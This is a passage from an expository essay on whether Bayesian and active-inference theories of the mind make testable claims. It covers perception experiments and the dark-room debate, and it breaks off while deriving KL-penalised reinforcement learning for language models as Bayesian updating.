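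Things seem to move more slowly when contrast is low, which may be why drivers speed up in fog. In 2002 Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson explained this illusion with a Bayesian model whose prior is that most things move slowly. At low contrast the evidence from the eyes is vague, so the prior has more influence and lowers the perceived speed. Weiss and colleagues admitted that they had no direct evidence for the prior. They also added a function relating actual to perceived contrast, and Bowers and Davis found no justification for it except that it improved the model's fit to the data.

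Then other researchers reported that fast-moving things can seem *faster* at low contrast. Stocker and Simoncelli answered that if their own data had shown this, a prior that rises again at high speeds would have fitted it. The world may contain more fast motion than the first prior allowed, and someone could check by filming ordinary scenes and measuring how fast things cross the view. But as long as the only reason for the second prior is the result it has to explain, one of the two priors would have fitted whether experiments found the illusion or its reverse.

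Another case, that of goalkeepers facing penalties, depends on the choice of utility function. Bar-Eli, Azar and Lurie found that keepers save penalties most often when they wait to see where the ball is going, yet they almost always jump before they can know. This looks irrational in highly trained athletes with a lot of money at stake. Bar-Eli and colleagues proposed that keepers care not only about saving goals but also about how it feels to let one in, which is worse after standing still than after diving. If the utility function includes that feeling, diving early may be optimal.

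That seems quite plausible as psychology. But if keepers had waited, they would have been optimal too, with a utility function that counted only goals. So "goalkeepers act optimally" fits both results, and neither is evidence for it. People have the same freedom to choose a utility function that fits the behavior when they attribute goals to a system. The narrower claim, that keepers dive to avoid looking idle, is easier to test. It suggests, for example, that they should wait more often in a private training session with nobody watching.

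Modellers can also adjust priors to fit one new finding after another. Dennis Norris built a model of reading in which the prior for each word was its frequency in the language, which accounts well for why people recognise common words faster. People also recognise words faster if they learned them young, and Norris suggested that the age at which a word is learned could also be thought of as influencing the prior. Bowers and Davis don't mind improving a model in this way, but they object to saying afterwards that its behaviour follows purely from the requirement to make optimal decisions.

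### Fitting one answer and fitting several

The arithmetic behind the complaint is simple enough to do by hand. Suppose an object is hidden somewhere along a line, and people have to point to it after seeing a noisy cue. They have learned that objects cluster around the zero mark with a variance of 4. (Variance is a measure of spread, the average squared distance from the mean.) The cue reads 10. If the prior and the noise both follow bell curves, the best estimate is a weighted average of the prior mean and the cue, and the weight on the cue is

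$$w = \frac{V}{V + N}$$

where *V* is the variance of the prior and *N* is the variance of the noise in the cue. With a noise variance of 1, the cue gets a weight of 4/5 and the estimate is 8. With a noise variance of 4, it gets a weight of 1/2 and the estimate is 5.

Suppose people point to 6 in the noisier condition, where the model predicted 5. A modeller who never measured people's prior can say its variance must be 6, since 6/(6 + 4) is 0.6, and the model then fits perfectly. Every answer between 0 and 10 fits some variance, so a single answer in that range can't refute the claim that people are Bayesian with *some* prior variance.

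But a variance of 6 also makes the weight 6/7 and the estimate 8.6 in the less noisy condition. If people actually pointed to 8 there, no single variance fits both answers.

The modeller can still fit both answers by adjusting the mean of the prior as well. A prior with a mean of 4 and a variance of 2 gives exactly 8 in the first condition and 6 in the second, but this uses two adjustable numbers to fit two answers. The same prior predicts an answer of 5 when the noise variance is 10, so a third condition could refute it. The modeller can avoid refutation indefinitely only by adding something adjustable for every new condition, such as an assumption that the cue in each one looked more or less noisy to people than the experimenter intended.

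A Bayesian model rules out possible results when it has fewer adjustable numbers than results to explain. The same standard is fair for the slow-speed prior. Weiss and colleagues related it to a variety of findings, and one prior that covers several illusions is more informative than a new prior for each. Smolin and Wilder's simple rules for language models served the same purpose.

### Frameworks and models

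Griffiths, Chater and two other Bayesian modellers, including Norris, who built the reading model, replied in the same journal with *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*. Their main answer is that Bowers and Davis have confused models with frameworks. A model is an account of one phenomenon with specific assumptions, and data can refute it. A framework is a general perspective and a set of tools for building models. Data can't refute it directly, but it can turn out to be productive, generating models whose new predictions succeed, or unproductive, generating models that constantly need patching.

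Griffiths and colleagues point out that the germ theory of disease is a framework in this sense. If doctors find no germ behind an illness, they can conclude that it has another cause, or that they haven't found the germ yet. But a specific claim within the framework, such as "this bacterium causes cholera", can turn out to be false. The rivals of Bayesian psychology are frameworks too. Someone who models the mind as a neural network has to choose its layout, learning rule, starting state and training examples, and none of these choices follows from the idea that minds are networks. They think that Bayesian models only *look* more flexible, because the people who build them have to declare their assumptions.

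The distinction between a framework and its models is a good one, but if a model's success is evidence for the framework, a model's failure has to be evidence against it. Suppose someone gives the framework a 50% chance of being on the right lines and expects its next model to succeed half the time. If a success would raise the 50% to 60%, a failure has to lower it to 40%, because Bayesian reasoning requires the two possible results to average out to the original 50%. Griffiths and colleagues more or less accept this when they allow that a framework can be unproductive. A framework can therefore lose support gradually, even though no single experiment refutes it.

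Like the theory of the Bayesian brain, "it predicts the next token" works as a framework. It yields predictions only with an added assumption, such as how often a certain riddle appears in the training text.

In their rejoinder, *Is That What Bayesians Believe?*, Bowers and Davis say they never claimed that Bayesian models had *more* free parameters than others. They say they stressed the models' flexibility because Bayesians so often advertise them as having fewer. They agree that the real question is whether the framework is productive, but answering it requires comparing Bayesian models with other kinds. They maintain that modellers rarely do this, and often choose weak alternatives when they do.

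On this last point, both sides mostly cite examples. Griffiths and colleagues list several comparisons, including one in which Ma and co-workers tested their Bayesian models of visual search against seven non-Bayesian alternatives. They also argue that a comparison isn't always appropriate, because explanations at different levels needn't compete. Aerodynamics and anatomy, for example, can both explain how a bird flies. This argument only helps if the Bayesian model is meant to describe the problem being solved, as aerodynamics does. Whether it is meant that way was the most confusing part of the exchange.

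### Three kinds of Bayesian

Bowers and Davis sort Bayesians by what they say about the procedure the mind follows.

- Extreme Bayesians think that psychology should describe only the problem and its ideal solution, and that asking how the mind gets there is hopeless or irrelevant.
- Methodological Bayesians use the ideal solution as a yardstick. People may come close to it by some quite different means, such as a simple rule of thumb.
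- Theoretical Bayesians hold that the mind really carries out Bayesian computations, or something close to them.

A procedure counts as Bayesian in the theoretical sense only if it stores priors as probability distributions, estimates likelihoods from incoming data, multiplies the two, and does this for at least some of the alternative hypotheses. Only the theoretical Bayesian makes a claim about the procedure, which is what Marr called the algorithmic level.

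Griffiths and colleagues reply that most Bayesians are methodological, and that theoretical Bayesians, under this definition, may not exist. Exact Bayesian calculation is far too slow for most real problems, so nobody thinks the brain does it. They describe a procedure that approximates Bayes' rule by storing examples of past events and, when something new happens, recalling the most similar ones. The stored examples serve as the prior and similarity serves as the likelihood, but the procedure never explicitly represents or multiplies probabilities.

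Bowers and Davis were surprised to be told that there might be nobody who held the view they criticised. They quote a 2011 article, co-written by Griffiths, about "pushing Bayesian models down through the algorithmic and implementation levels", which sounds like a claim about procedure. Jones and Love had received a similar reply a year before Bowers and Davis did. They had criticised "Bayesian fundamentalism", the practice of building theories from the task and the environment with little regard to what goes on inside the head, and Chater and other leading Bayesians answered that no such practice existed.

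Bayesians who make different claims are not necessarily being evasive, since they may disagree with each other or have changed their minds. But readers need to know which claim a Bayesian is making, because different evidence bears on each. If people's answers match the ideal solution, that directly supports the yardstick claim, but it supports the claim about procedure only if other procedures would probably have given different answers.

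There is little evidence that the brain follows a Bayesian procedure. The psychologist Dobromir Rahnev has argued that there is as yet none for the realist version of the theory, on which brains actually are Bayesian machines. *The myth of the Bayesian brain* (Mangalam, 2025) cites Colombo and Seriès for the related point that many Bayesian models work mainly as descriptions and don't correspond to identifiable neural mechanisms, so Bayesian behaviour is not enough to show that the brain itself is Bayesian.

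Recordings from neurons haven't settled the question. One theory predicts that a neuron receiving both sight and sound should respond with the sum of its two separate responses, or somewhat less when it is close to its maximum firing rate. Many neurons in the cat midbrain do this. Others respond with more than the sum, and the theory's proponents suggested ways to accommodate those too. Bowers and Davis conclude that because neurons respond in every possible way, the ones that fit the theory shouldn't count as support for it. Griffiths and colleagues are more optimistic, and cite later recordings in which neurons combined signals in a way that took each signal's reliability into account.

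### Criteria for refuting the theory

Mangalam complains that Bayesians write as though the brain computes with probabilities when they present a success, but say it only behaves *as if* it did when a result goes against them. An as-if description fits what a system does but leaves open how the system works inside. Mangalam lists this retreat as one of four standard responses to unfavorable results. The others are to adjust the priors, to say that the brain's inference is suboptimal, and to move the claim to a different level of analysis.

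An as-if description is fine if it is presented as one from the start. "This program plays as if it wanted to win" is a risky claim about a chess program's next move, even if the program only reads moves from a table. Retreating to an as-if description after the result is a problem, because earlier successes were credited to the stronger claim.

To pin the theory down, Mangalam proposes seven findings that would count against it or its close relatives:

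- neurons that supposedly signal prediction errors respond no differently when something unexpected happens;
- expectations have no effect on brain activity or behaviour;
- disturbing higher brain areas leaves the error signals in lower areas unchanged;
- uncertainty has no effect on how strongly the brain weighs an error;
- people keep departing from the Bayesian answer in tightly controlled tasks;
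- researchers fail to find neurons that carry out the proposed computations;
- Bayesian accounts of mental illness fail to predict symptoms or the effects of treatment in new patients.

These criteria are useful, but some would show much more than others. Several are about predictive coding, a specific proposal about how signals pass between brain areas, and someone could reject it and keep the rest of the theory. Mangalam also attacks the free energy principle, which is a separate and still broader theory. Passing the second criterion is easy and means little, because nearly every theory of perception allows for some effect of expectations.

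The criterion about controlled tasks comes closest to the dispute between Bowers and Davis and their critics. Mangalam says that the departures must be ones that noise, heuristics or approximation can't explain. But the standard defence of the theory is that people approximate, so the criterion can test the theory only if someone says beforehand which approximation people use and which errors it should produce.

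### Sight and touch

Some experiments did test a Bayesian prediction that could have failed. The best known, by Ernst and Banks (2002), examined how people combine sight and touch. Four people judged the height of a ridge about 55 mm tall. They saw it as dots in a 3D display and felt it between finger and thumb through two devices that pushed back as a solid object would.

Ernst and Banks measured touch and sight separately. With touch alone, people could reliably tell two ridges apart when their heights differed by about 8.5%. With sight alone, they needed a difference of about 4%, which rose to about 20% as the experimenters made the picture noisier by scattering its dots in depth. Ernst and Banks took half of these measurements before the main experiment and half after it.

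From these figures they could work out what people should do with both senses together. The ideal rule weights each sense by its reliability, which is one divided by its variance. The variance goes up with the square of the threshold, so the weight on sight should be

$$w_{\text{sight}} = \frac{T_{\text{touch}}^2}{T_{\text{sight}}^2 + T_{\text{touch}}^2}$$

where *T* is the smallest difference people could reliably detect. With a clear picture that comes to about 0.82, and with the noisiest picture to about 0.15. There was nothing left to adjust.

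In the main experiment, the seen and felt heights of a ridge sometimes differed by up to 6 mm, though none of the four participants noticed. If people follow the rule, a ridge that looked 58 mm tall and felt 52 mm tall should seem about 57 mm tall when the picture is clear and about 53 mm when it is noisiest. The results were very close to the predictions at all four noise levels. Since the noise changed at random from one trial to the next, people must have set the weights within the one second that each ridge was available.

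The rule also predicts that people judge more precisely with two senses than with one. When sight and touch are equally reliable, using both should lower the threshold by about 29%. Someone who relied on the better sense each time would not get this benefit. The measured thresholds were again similar to the predicted ones.

Mangalam uses this experiment as an example of fitting after the fact, and says that such studies typically infer their priors and likelihoods from the behaviour they are meant to explain. That criticism doesn't seem right for this experiment. Ernst and Banks took their figures from behaviour in a different task, where people used one sense at a time, and the combined judgements could easily have differed from the prediction.

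The experiment supports a narrower conclusion than its fame suggests, though. Ernst and Banks assumed a flat prior, one that treats all heights as equally likely, so they tested how people weigh two pieces of evidence, not how people use prior knowledge. They also didn't show that the brain calculates variances, and they sketched how two groups of neurons could produce the right weights automatically, because a noisier picture would spread the visual group's activity more widely. Bowers and Davis add that non-Bayesian procedures can also combine cues nearly ideally, and that researchers in this area have hardly tried to rule them out.

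### Guessing how long people live

In 2006, Griffiths and Tenenbaum tested people's priors directly by asking about things whose true distribution anyone can look up. Students made predictions about eight kinds of quantity. In one question, they imagined assessing an insurance case for a man and predicted the age at which he would die. The man was 18, 39, 61, 83 or 96, depending on the group.

Here the prior is the distribution of life spans, which Griffiths and Tenenbaum took from real data. The likelihood is the chance of meeting the man at his current age, given his total life span. They assumed that he is equally likely to be met at any moment of his life, so someone who lives to 80 has a one in 80 chance of being met at each age before that. The prediction is the median of the posterior, the age he is as likely to die before as after.

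A simplified example shows how the predictions should change with age. Suppose 20% of men live to 60, 60% to 80 and 20% to 100. For a man of 18, all three life spans are possible, with posterior probabilities of 26%, 58% and 16%, and the median is 80. For a man of 61, a life span of 60 is ruled out, but the median is still 80. For a man of 83, only 100 is left, so the prediction jumps to 100. With real life spans, the prediction also stays level for younger men, but then rises smoothly.

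The students' predictions often matched the ideal ones. Griffiths and Tenenbaum concluded that people have accurate priors for everyday quantities and use them nearly optimally, and that this was inconsistent with simple rules of thumb that ignore priors. Griffiths and colleagues later cited this study as proof that Bayesians do measure their assumptions when they want to show that people are optimal. They have a good case, because nobody could adjust the distribution of life spans to fit the students' predictions.

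But the prediction isn't unique to the Bayesian model. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei built another model, in which each person bases the answer on just two remembered examples, and it fitted the data equally well. Bowers and Davis suggest that the students may have used an even simpler rule, answering about 75 for the younger men because they knew people live to about that age, and adding a few years to the current age for the older ones. That rule also produces answers that stay level at first and then rise.

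In 2009 Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish ran new experiments in which the Bayesian model did better than the two-memory rival. Bowers and Davis still regard that rival as a straw man, because its inventors built it to show that the original conclusion was too strong and never meant it as a serious theory of how people think. A fair comparison would need a version of the "about 75" rule worked out for all eight kinds of quantity.

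The two-memory model is a serious challenge to theoretical Bayesians, because two memories are not a stored probability distribution. It doesn't threaten methodological Bayesians. Someone who answers from a few remembered cases is in effect taking a small sample from the prior, which a methodological Bayesian can treat as a rough approximation of the ideal answer.

### Changing the conditions

Maloney and Mamassian (2009), in *Bayesian decision theory as a model of human visual perception*, argue that the theory requires people to perform near-ideally, but that this is too weak a test on its own because other procedures can perform well too. Their example is a learner that knows nothing about probability and builds, by trial and error, a look-up table of how to respond in each situation it has met. With enough practice, it will appear to weigh prior and evidence perfectly.

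The difference should show when the noise in a cue changes. Someone who knows the prior and can judge the noise should handle a new level correctly straight away, because they only have to put a new value of *N* into the formula for the weight. The look-up learner has no entry for the new level and has to practise first. Maloney and Mamassian call tests of this kind transfer criteria.

Sato and Kording ran such a test in 2014. People practised with one prior and two levels of noise. The prior then changed, and they practised the new one with only one of the noise levels. When the other noise level returned, they immediately weighted the evidence differently from before, although they had no feedback and had never met that combination of prior and noise. This counts in favour of the Bayesian account, because a lookup table would have had no entry for the combination.

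In *Bayesian transfer in a complex spatial localization task*, Kiryakova, Aston and colleagues (2020) made the task harder. People had to catch a hidden octopus by moving a net along a screen. A white octopus usually hid around one spot and a black one around another, and the position of one varied more than that of the other. On each trial, eight dots scattered around the octopus served as a cue. In the first three of five 300-trial blocks, the scatter was small or medium. In the fourth, the experimenters added trials with twice the medium scatter.

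For the octopus that strays further, the formula from the worked example gives an ideal weight on the dots of about 0.85 with medium scatter and about 0.58 with large scatter. So people should have trusted the new cue a good deal less from the moment it appeared.

The 26 people in the first experiment trusted it only slightly less, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.103, meaning chance alone would produce a gap at least this big about one time in ten). A learner filling in a table would be expected to trust it less with practice, but these participants didn't. Kiryakova and colleagues therefore don't claim that the look-up account explains the results better.

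In a second experiment, 12 new people also got a hint that one octopus tends to stay in a particular area while the other moves quite a bit. This time people gave the new cue significantly less weight than the medium one (p = 0.034), but still far more than they should have. In a third experiment, people saw all the levels of scatter from the start, and their weights were still far from the ideal.

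People had learned the priors almost perfectly but failed to use them as the theory says, so the usual defense, that they had the wrong prior, doesn't fit. On some trials there were no dots, and people had to guess where the octopus was from experience alone. In the first experiment, their guesses had a typical spread of 1.4% of the screen's width for one octopus and 2.5% for the other, against true figures of 1.3% and 2.5%. Kiryakova and colleagues found that a simpler model, in which people weight the cue only by their own internal noise in using it, captured much of the departure from the ideal.

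This failure is much more informative than most in the literature. It counts against one specific model, in which people combine what they know about both octopuses with the dots, giving each source of information its ideal weight. It doesn't refute the Bayesian framework, and Sato and Kording's result still stands for a simpler task.

### When a Bayesian model has content

In the experiments that could have shown a model to be wrong, researchers measured its assumptions in advance, or at least separately from the result to be explained. Ernst and Banks measured the reliability of each sense, Griffiths and Tenenbaum looked up life spans, and Kiryakova and colleagues tested people without the dots. Bowers and Davis similarly say that modellers should set their priors and likelihoods without regard to the data they want to explain.

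The assumptions also have to stay fixed from one condition to the next, and in research on a well-known puzzle they didn't. People see four cards marked A, K, 2 and 7, and have to say which ones to turn over to test the rule that a card with an A on one side has a 2 on the other. The logical choice is A and 7, since only those could break the rule. Most people leave out the 7, and many choose the 2. Oaksford and Chater showed that A and 2 are the most informative cards if A's and 2's are rare. But in a related task, where people judge whether a conclusion follows from an "if" statement, the same model fitted the results of 65 experiments only if it assumed that the things mentioned in the statement were fairly common.

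Oaksford and Chater reply that the tasks differ, because one presents the rule as a guess and the other as a fact. They may be right, and a prior can reasonably vary with the situation, as when we expect an oncoming car to move faster than a leaf. But if the prior can change between tasks, someone has to measure the change, for example by asking people in each task how common they thought A's and 2's were.

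Finally, testing the model requires a rival that makes different predictions. The students' guesses about life spans fitted the Bayesian model well, but if the rule about living to 75 fits them equally well, the guesses don't favour either.

It can take some work to find a result that fits one account but not another. Suppose 70% of the cards in a pack say A and the rest say B, and people have to guess each card. The best policy is to say A every time, which is right 70% of the time. Most people say A on about 70% of the trials, which makes them right only 58% of the time. Some Bayesians explain this by saying that people are looking for patterns in the sequence and trying out hypotheses at random, the more probable ones more often. Bowers and Davis prefer a simple learning rule, in which people stick with a guess that was right and switch after one that was wrong. Both explanations predict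 that people will say A about 70% of the time. When experimenters changed the task so that patterns couldn't help, people carried on as before, which counts against the Bayesian explanation.

Griffiths and colleagues reply that when people make one-off judgements, such as the life-span guesses, the spread of their answers resembles the Bayesian posterior. The simple form of sticking and switching can't explain this, because there is no earlier guess to be rewarded. But they add that a procedure built on the same principle can be made to sample from a posterior, so the two accounts may again partly be describing the same process at different levels.

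Even a model that meets all these conditions shows only that people behave in a Bayesian way on the task the researchers chose. *How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition?* argues from a series of case studies that the way researchers choose tasks and models weakens broader claims. If researchers try ten tasks and write up only the three in which people look optimal, readers will overestimate how often people are optimal, even if all three models are testable.

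## How goals can be rewritten as predictions

Most Bayesian models of behaviour represent what people want with a utility function, separate from what they believe. The neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory has no utility function. In his theory, an animal's wanting food means that it predicts it will be fed and acts to make the prediction true. If wants can take the form of predictions, calling a system a predictor doesn't rule out that it has goals. Goals can be rewritten as predictions in a similar way, with simpler mathematics, for language models after reinforcement learning.

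### Direction of fit

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he puts in his basket. The two lists may end up identical. But if both lists include butter and the basket contains margarine instead, the shopper should swap the margarine for butter, whereas the detective should correct his list.

Philosophers say that beliefs and desires differ in their direction of fit. *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* (Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, 2024) explains that a belief that doesn't match the world ought to change, whereas a desire that doesn't match the world gives a person reason to change the world. On the view the paper calls Humean, after David Hume, explaining an action requires both a belief and a desire. For example, believing that there is water in the tap doesn't lead someone to drink unless they also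 want water.

Pre-training adjusts a model's weights to match fixed text, so a base model's probabilities are like the detective's list, which is meant to match what the shopper buys. On the aim reading, a system's predictions would work like the shopper's list, and the system would act to make the world match them. Friston's theory in effect applies the aim reading to all living things.

### Surprise, free energy and action

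The free energy principle is Friston's general claim that living things persist by keeping a quantity called free energy low. Active inference is the account of how they do this through perception and action.

The account begins with surprise, defined as minus the logarithm of the probability that an animal's model of the world assigns to the animal's sensations. This is the same formula as the log loss, with sensations in place of tokens. A fish out of water has sensations that are very improbable for a fish. Fish that often had them would die, so the fish that exist mostly avoid them.

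An animal usually can't calculate its surprise, because it would have to add up all the ways in which every possible cause could have produced the sensation. It can calculate free energy, which *Brain activity and cognition* defines as surprise plus a second term:

$$F = -\ln p(s \mid m) + D\big(q(c)\,\|\,p(c \mid s, m)\big)$$

Here *s* is the sensation, *m* is the model, and *q* is the animal's current guess about the cause *c*. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the guess is from the answer that Bayes' rule would give. It is the average log ratio of the two probabilities, weighted by the guess. The divergence is zero if the two agree and positive if they don't, so free energy is never lower than surprise.

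Suppose someone hears a rustle in a hedge. Their model gives a 20% chance that a cat is in there, which would make a rustle 90% likely, and an 80% chance that there is only wind, which would make it 40% likely. The overall probability of a rustle is therefore 0.5, and its surprise is 0.69. Given the rustle, Bayes' rule puts the chance of a cat at 36%. If the person is instead 90% sure that it is a cat, the divergence between their belief and the Bayesian answer is 0.64, and the free energy is the sum of surprise and divergence, 1.33. Revising their belief to 36% lowers the free energy to 0.69. Given this model, perception can't lower it any further, because the person has already heard the rustle.

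Action can lower free energy further by changing what the person senses next. Suppose a person's model gives a 95% probability to feeling comfortable and 5% to feeling too hot. Feeling too hot then has a surprise of 3.00 and feeling comfortable 0.05, so opening a window on a hot day removes most of the surprise. To produce the movement, the brain predicts the sensations of an arm already at the window, and reflexes move the arm until the real sensations match.

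The 95% in this example isn't a record of how often the person has been comfortable. If it were an ordinary belief, a month-long heatwave would have changed it, but someone who has sweltered through one still opens the window.

### Preferences as a prior

In a recent textbook quoted by Junker and colleagues, Friston and two co-authors write that active inference replaces value with prior belief. They add that this will seem strange to anyone trained in reinforcement learning, where the two are separate.

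The replacement is easy to carry out. Take any utility function *U* over a list of outcomes, and define a prior over the same outcomes by

$$C(o) = \frac{e^{U(o)}}{Z}$$

where *Z* is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose someone values a holiday by the sea at 2, one in the mountains at 1, and staying at home at 0. The formula gives these outcomes probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and surprises of 0.41, 1.41 and 2.41. Each unit of utility lost adds exactly one unit of surprise, so the choice with the highest expected utility is always the choice with the lowest expected surprise.

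The recipe works for any utilities. A blackmailer who wants money can be described as someone who confidently predicts being paid and acts to make that prediction come true. So saying that a system minimises surprise doesn't rule out any set of goals, as long as the person saying it can choose the prior freely.

Recent versions of the theory translate utilities and also account for the value of information. An agent scores each possible plan by its expected free energy, which depends partly on how close the plan is likely to bring the agent to its preferred outcomes and partly on how much uncertainty the plan would resolve. Such an agent will sometimes seek information before trying to get what it prefers. Lundh (2026), in a review of the textbook *Active Inference*, quotes Friston's example of someone who enters a dark room and turns on the light.

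### Why not sit in the dark?

If animals minimise surprise, it seems they should find a dark, quiet room and stay there, because nothing in it would surprise them. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) discuss this objection in *Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem*, in the form of a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher.

Thornton, the information theorist, poses a dilemma for the hypothesis that animals minimize surprise. If surprise depends only on how often each sensation has occurred, animals should head for the dark room, but they don't. If it depends on whatever model the animal has, that problem goes away, but the hypothesis looks true by definition.

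Friston replies that surprise is always relative to a model, so even constant darkness can be surprising. Suppose a person's model gives a probability of 1% to spending the day in darkness, while a cave beetle's gives it 99%. The surprise is 4.61 for the person and 0.01 for the beetle, so the person leaves and the beetle stays. Friston notes that some animals are adapted to caves, and accepts that his argument contains a tautology. He compares it to the one in natural selection, where creatures exist because they are fit and count as fit because they exist.

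Thornton then imagines four robots built to film football matches. All four minimise surprise and have a pink blob in the corner of their picture, but they assign probabilities differently. One models solid objects and crashes into a barrier while trying to see the blob's edge more sharply. Another assigns blobs a high probability and does nothing. A third assigns plain patches of colour a low probability and wanders round the stadium until it comes across a tartan flag. The last has a model of football, works out that there is a pink elephant on the pitch, and flees.

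The philosopher Clark answers that natural selection would leave only robots with suitable models. Friston adds that for each environment, a single model has the lowest free energy. Clark finds this hard to accept, since many species survive in the same wood, each in its own way. I think Clark is right, and in any case we can infer from selection only that the surviving models are good enough, not what they contain.

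In *The Dark Room Problem*, Sun and Firestone (2020) grant that Friston's reply explains why people leave the dark room, but object that it could explain any other behaviour as well. On his account, people dance because they predict that they won't stay still, and give to charity because they predict that they will do good deeds. Sun and Firestone compare this to the psychologist B. F. Skinner's attempt to explain all behaviour by reinforcement. Skinner said that people who talk to themselves, though nobody rewards them for it, are reinforcing themselves. The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that the word "reinforcement" explains nothing if it covers whatever people do.

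The example of the person and the beetle depends entirely on the figures of 1% and 99%. Bowers and Davis's complaint therefore applies here too, and the remedy is the same: fix the prior by other means first. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020) say much the same in their reply, *Controlled Optimism*. They argue that once a researcher has specified an organism, its surroundings and its initial expectations, the rest of its behaviour must follow, and the theory makes very testable claims. That seems right about each model of a particular organism, though not about the general framework.

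Van de Cruys and colleagues also point out that ordinary explanations can be just as circular, as when we say that people give to charity because they want to be charitable. This is a fair point, but it doesn't help either side, because explanations that appeal to wants must also avoid circularity.

Seth and colleagues (2020) instead defend the theory by appealing to curiosity. They argue that leaving the room brings more surprise now but allows better predictions later. Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, respond with the case of a terminally ill patient who finally takes an exciting trip, despite having little time left to benefit from better predictions. They also complain that nobody has said whether the benefit may lie a day ahead or a lifetime ahead.

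### How could a prediction move anyone?

A person in the dark room would eventually get hungry, but the philosopher Colin Klein (2018) points out in *What do predictive coders want?* that this hunger is easy to predict: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die". If the person predicts this correctly, there is no prediction error for them to correct by leaving.

Defenders of the theory reply that the brain predicts a full stomach and keeps predicting it until the person eats. But a mismatch between a prediction and the world can always be removed by changing either one, and it is usually easier to drop the prediction than to find food. The prediction therefore has to persist despite some contrary evidence, but not all of it, because people stop drinking water when they learn that it is contaminated, and people on hunger strike manage not to eat. One could add exceptions ("when I am thirsty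 I drink, unless the water is contaminated, or I am fasting, or..."), but the list would never end. Klein concludes that the proposed solutions either get people's behaviour wrong or require more computation than is feasible.

Van de Cruys and colleagues answer that predictions differ in precision, which is roughly how much confidence the brain has in them. Precise predictions drive action, while imprecise ones are revised in light of evidence. In a hunger striker, a social or ideological expectation is temporarily more precise than the expectation of being fed. Precision can be innate or come from habit or other people. On this account, a prediction's direction of fit isn't fixed. A child who sees herself as brilliant at maths may work to make it true, or she may find out that it isn't and change her mind.

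This explains how a single kind of state could do both jobs at different times, but it works less well when someone seems to need both at once. Sun and Firestone describe a person who expects to drink too much tonight and asks friends to keep an eye on them. If confident predictions fulfil themselves, this one should make the person drink more. People often try to prove their own predictions wrong, and nobody canvasses for a politician to make a prediction of victory come true. A defender could say that the theory's predictions are not the ones people consciously make. Litwin and Miłkowski (2020), in *Unification by Fiat*, warn against switching between these two senses of "prediction". If the "prediction" that drives a person to stay sober is not something the person expects, it is hard to see how it differs from a desire.

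I think the best answer to Klein is to allow more than one kind of prediction. Junker and colleagues show that the mathematical models in recent work on active inference already separate two kinds. Some tables in these models hold the agent's expectations about its surroundings, and a separate table holds its preferred outcomes. An agent that prefers seeing red but lives somewhere entirely blue learns to expect blue while still preferring red. Similarly, a person can expect to drink too much and prefer not to.

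The agent also needs a separate rule for changing its preferences. Junker and colleagues discuss a model in which the agent learns what it prefers by counting what it has experienced. If such an agent happened to order spaghetti slightly more often than other dishes, it would order it more and more until it was eating spaghetti every night. In simulations, agents that met obstacles more often than their goal learned to seek out the obstacles.

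The agent revises some of the probabilities in these tables to match its surroundings and uses the others to decide how to change its surroundings. This is the difference between the detective's list and the shopper's, so the Humean distinction between belief and desire remains even if an author calls them all "beliefs" because they are probabilities.

### Friston on "as if"

Friston and his colleagues often write that the brain behaves "as if" it were making inferences. In *The Physics of 'As If'*, a comment on Michael Kirchhoff's book *The Idealized Mind*, Friston explains that the phrase refers to a mathematical equivalence that people can interpret in several ways. The equations that describe the activity of neurons can also be read as equations for inference under a model.

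Kirchhoff argues that this reading works only for an idealised brain. Friston replies, in part, that some idealisations are exact. He says an astronomer can describe the moon's motion exactly by treating it as a sphere with a position and a velocity, although someone who wants to land there needs to know about the craters. Friston claims that, at a suitable scale, inference also describes the brain exactly. Klein, by contrast, argues that the free energy principle escapes the dark room problem only by becoming an idealisation that is literally false.

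The two disagree about whether the description is exact, but even an exact description can leave out details, such as whether a brain stores what it wants separately from what it expects, and what signals it sends. Klein (2020), in a note called *Predictive Processing*, imagines opening your front door and seeing an elephant. If the brain passes upwards only the error in its last guess, then either that signal is as detailed as the sight of the elephant, which saves nothing, or the brain needs several rounds of guessing, which takes time and would be risky if the animal were a lion. Timing could count against a specific proposal about how the brain uses prediction errors, but not against the claim that goals can be rewritten as predictions.

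Friston also says that the equivalence permits a teleological reading, or one in terms of purposes. So even the theory's founder doesn't use the vocabulary of inference to exclude goals. But the equivalence isn't evidence for goals either. Mangalam complains that researchers have drawn the theory's boundary between a system and its surroundings even around candle flames. If a flame fits the theory's description as well as a mouse does, learning that something fits it should not change anyone's estimate of whether it has goals.

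### Reinforcement learning as Bayesian updating

For language models, translating between goals and predictions takes only a few lines of mathematics. If developers trained a model only to maximise reward, the best policy would be to produce the highest-scoring text every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this distribution collapse in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. They note that nobody wants a model that can write only one thing, and that the collapse would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

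To prevent it, developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model. Training then aims to maximise

$$J(\pi) = \text{average reward under } \pi \;-\; \beta\, D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where *π* is the new policy, *π*₀ is the base model, and *D* is again the KL divergence. The number *β* sets how much reward it takes to justify a given departure from the base model. The policy with the highest score is

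$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{\pi_0(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where *r(x)* is the reward for text *x*. The new probability is proportional to the base probability times the exponential of the reward over *β*.

Suppose a base model answers a certain question rudely 90% of the time and politely 10% of the time. Rude answers earn 0, polite ones earn 1, and *β* is 0.25. The exponential is 1 for rude answers and e⁴, about 54.6, for polite ones. Multiplying by the base probabilities gives 0.9 and 5.46, and dividing each by their sum gives about 0.14 and 0.86. So the best policy is to be polite 86% of the time, as one can check by scoring some alternatives:

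| Polite answers | Average reward | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (base model) | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| 86% | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.42 |

The general proof is short. Solving the formula for the reward and putting the result into the definition of *J* gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\, D(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

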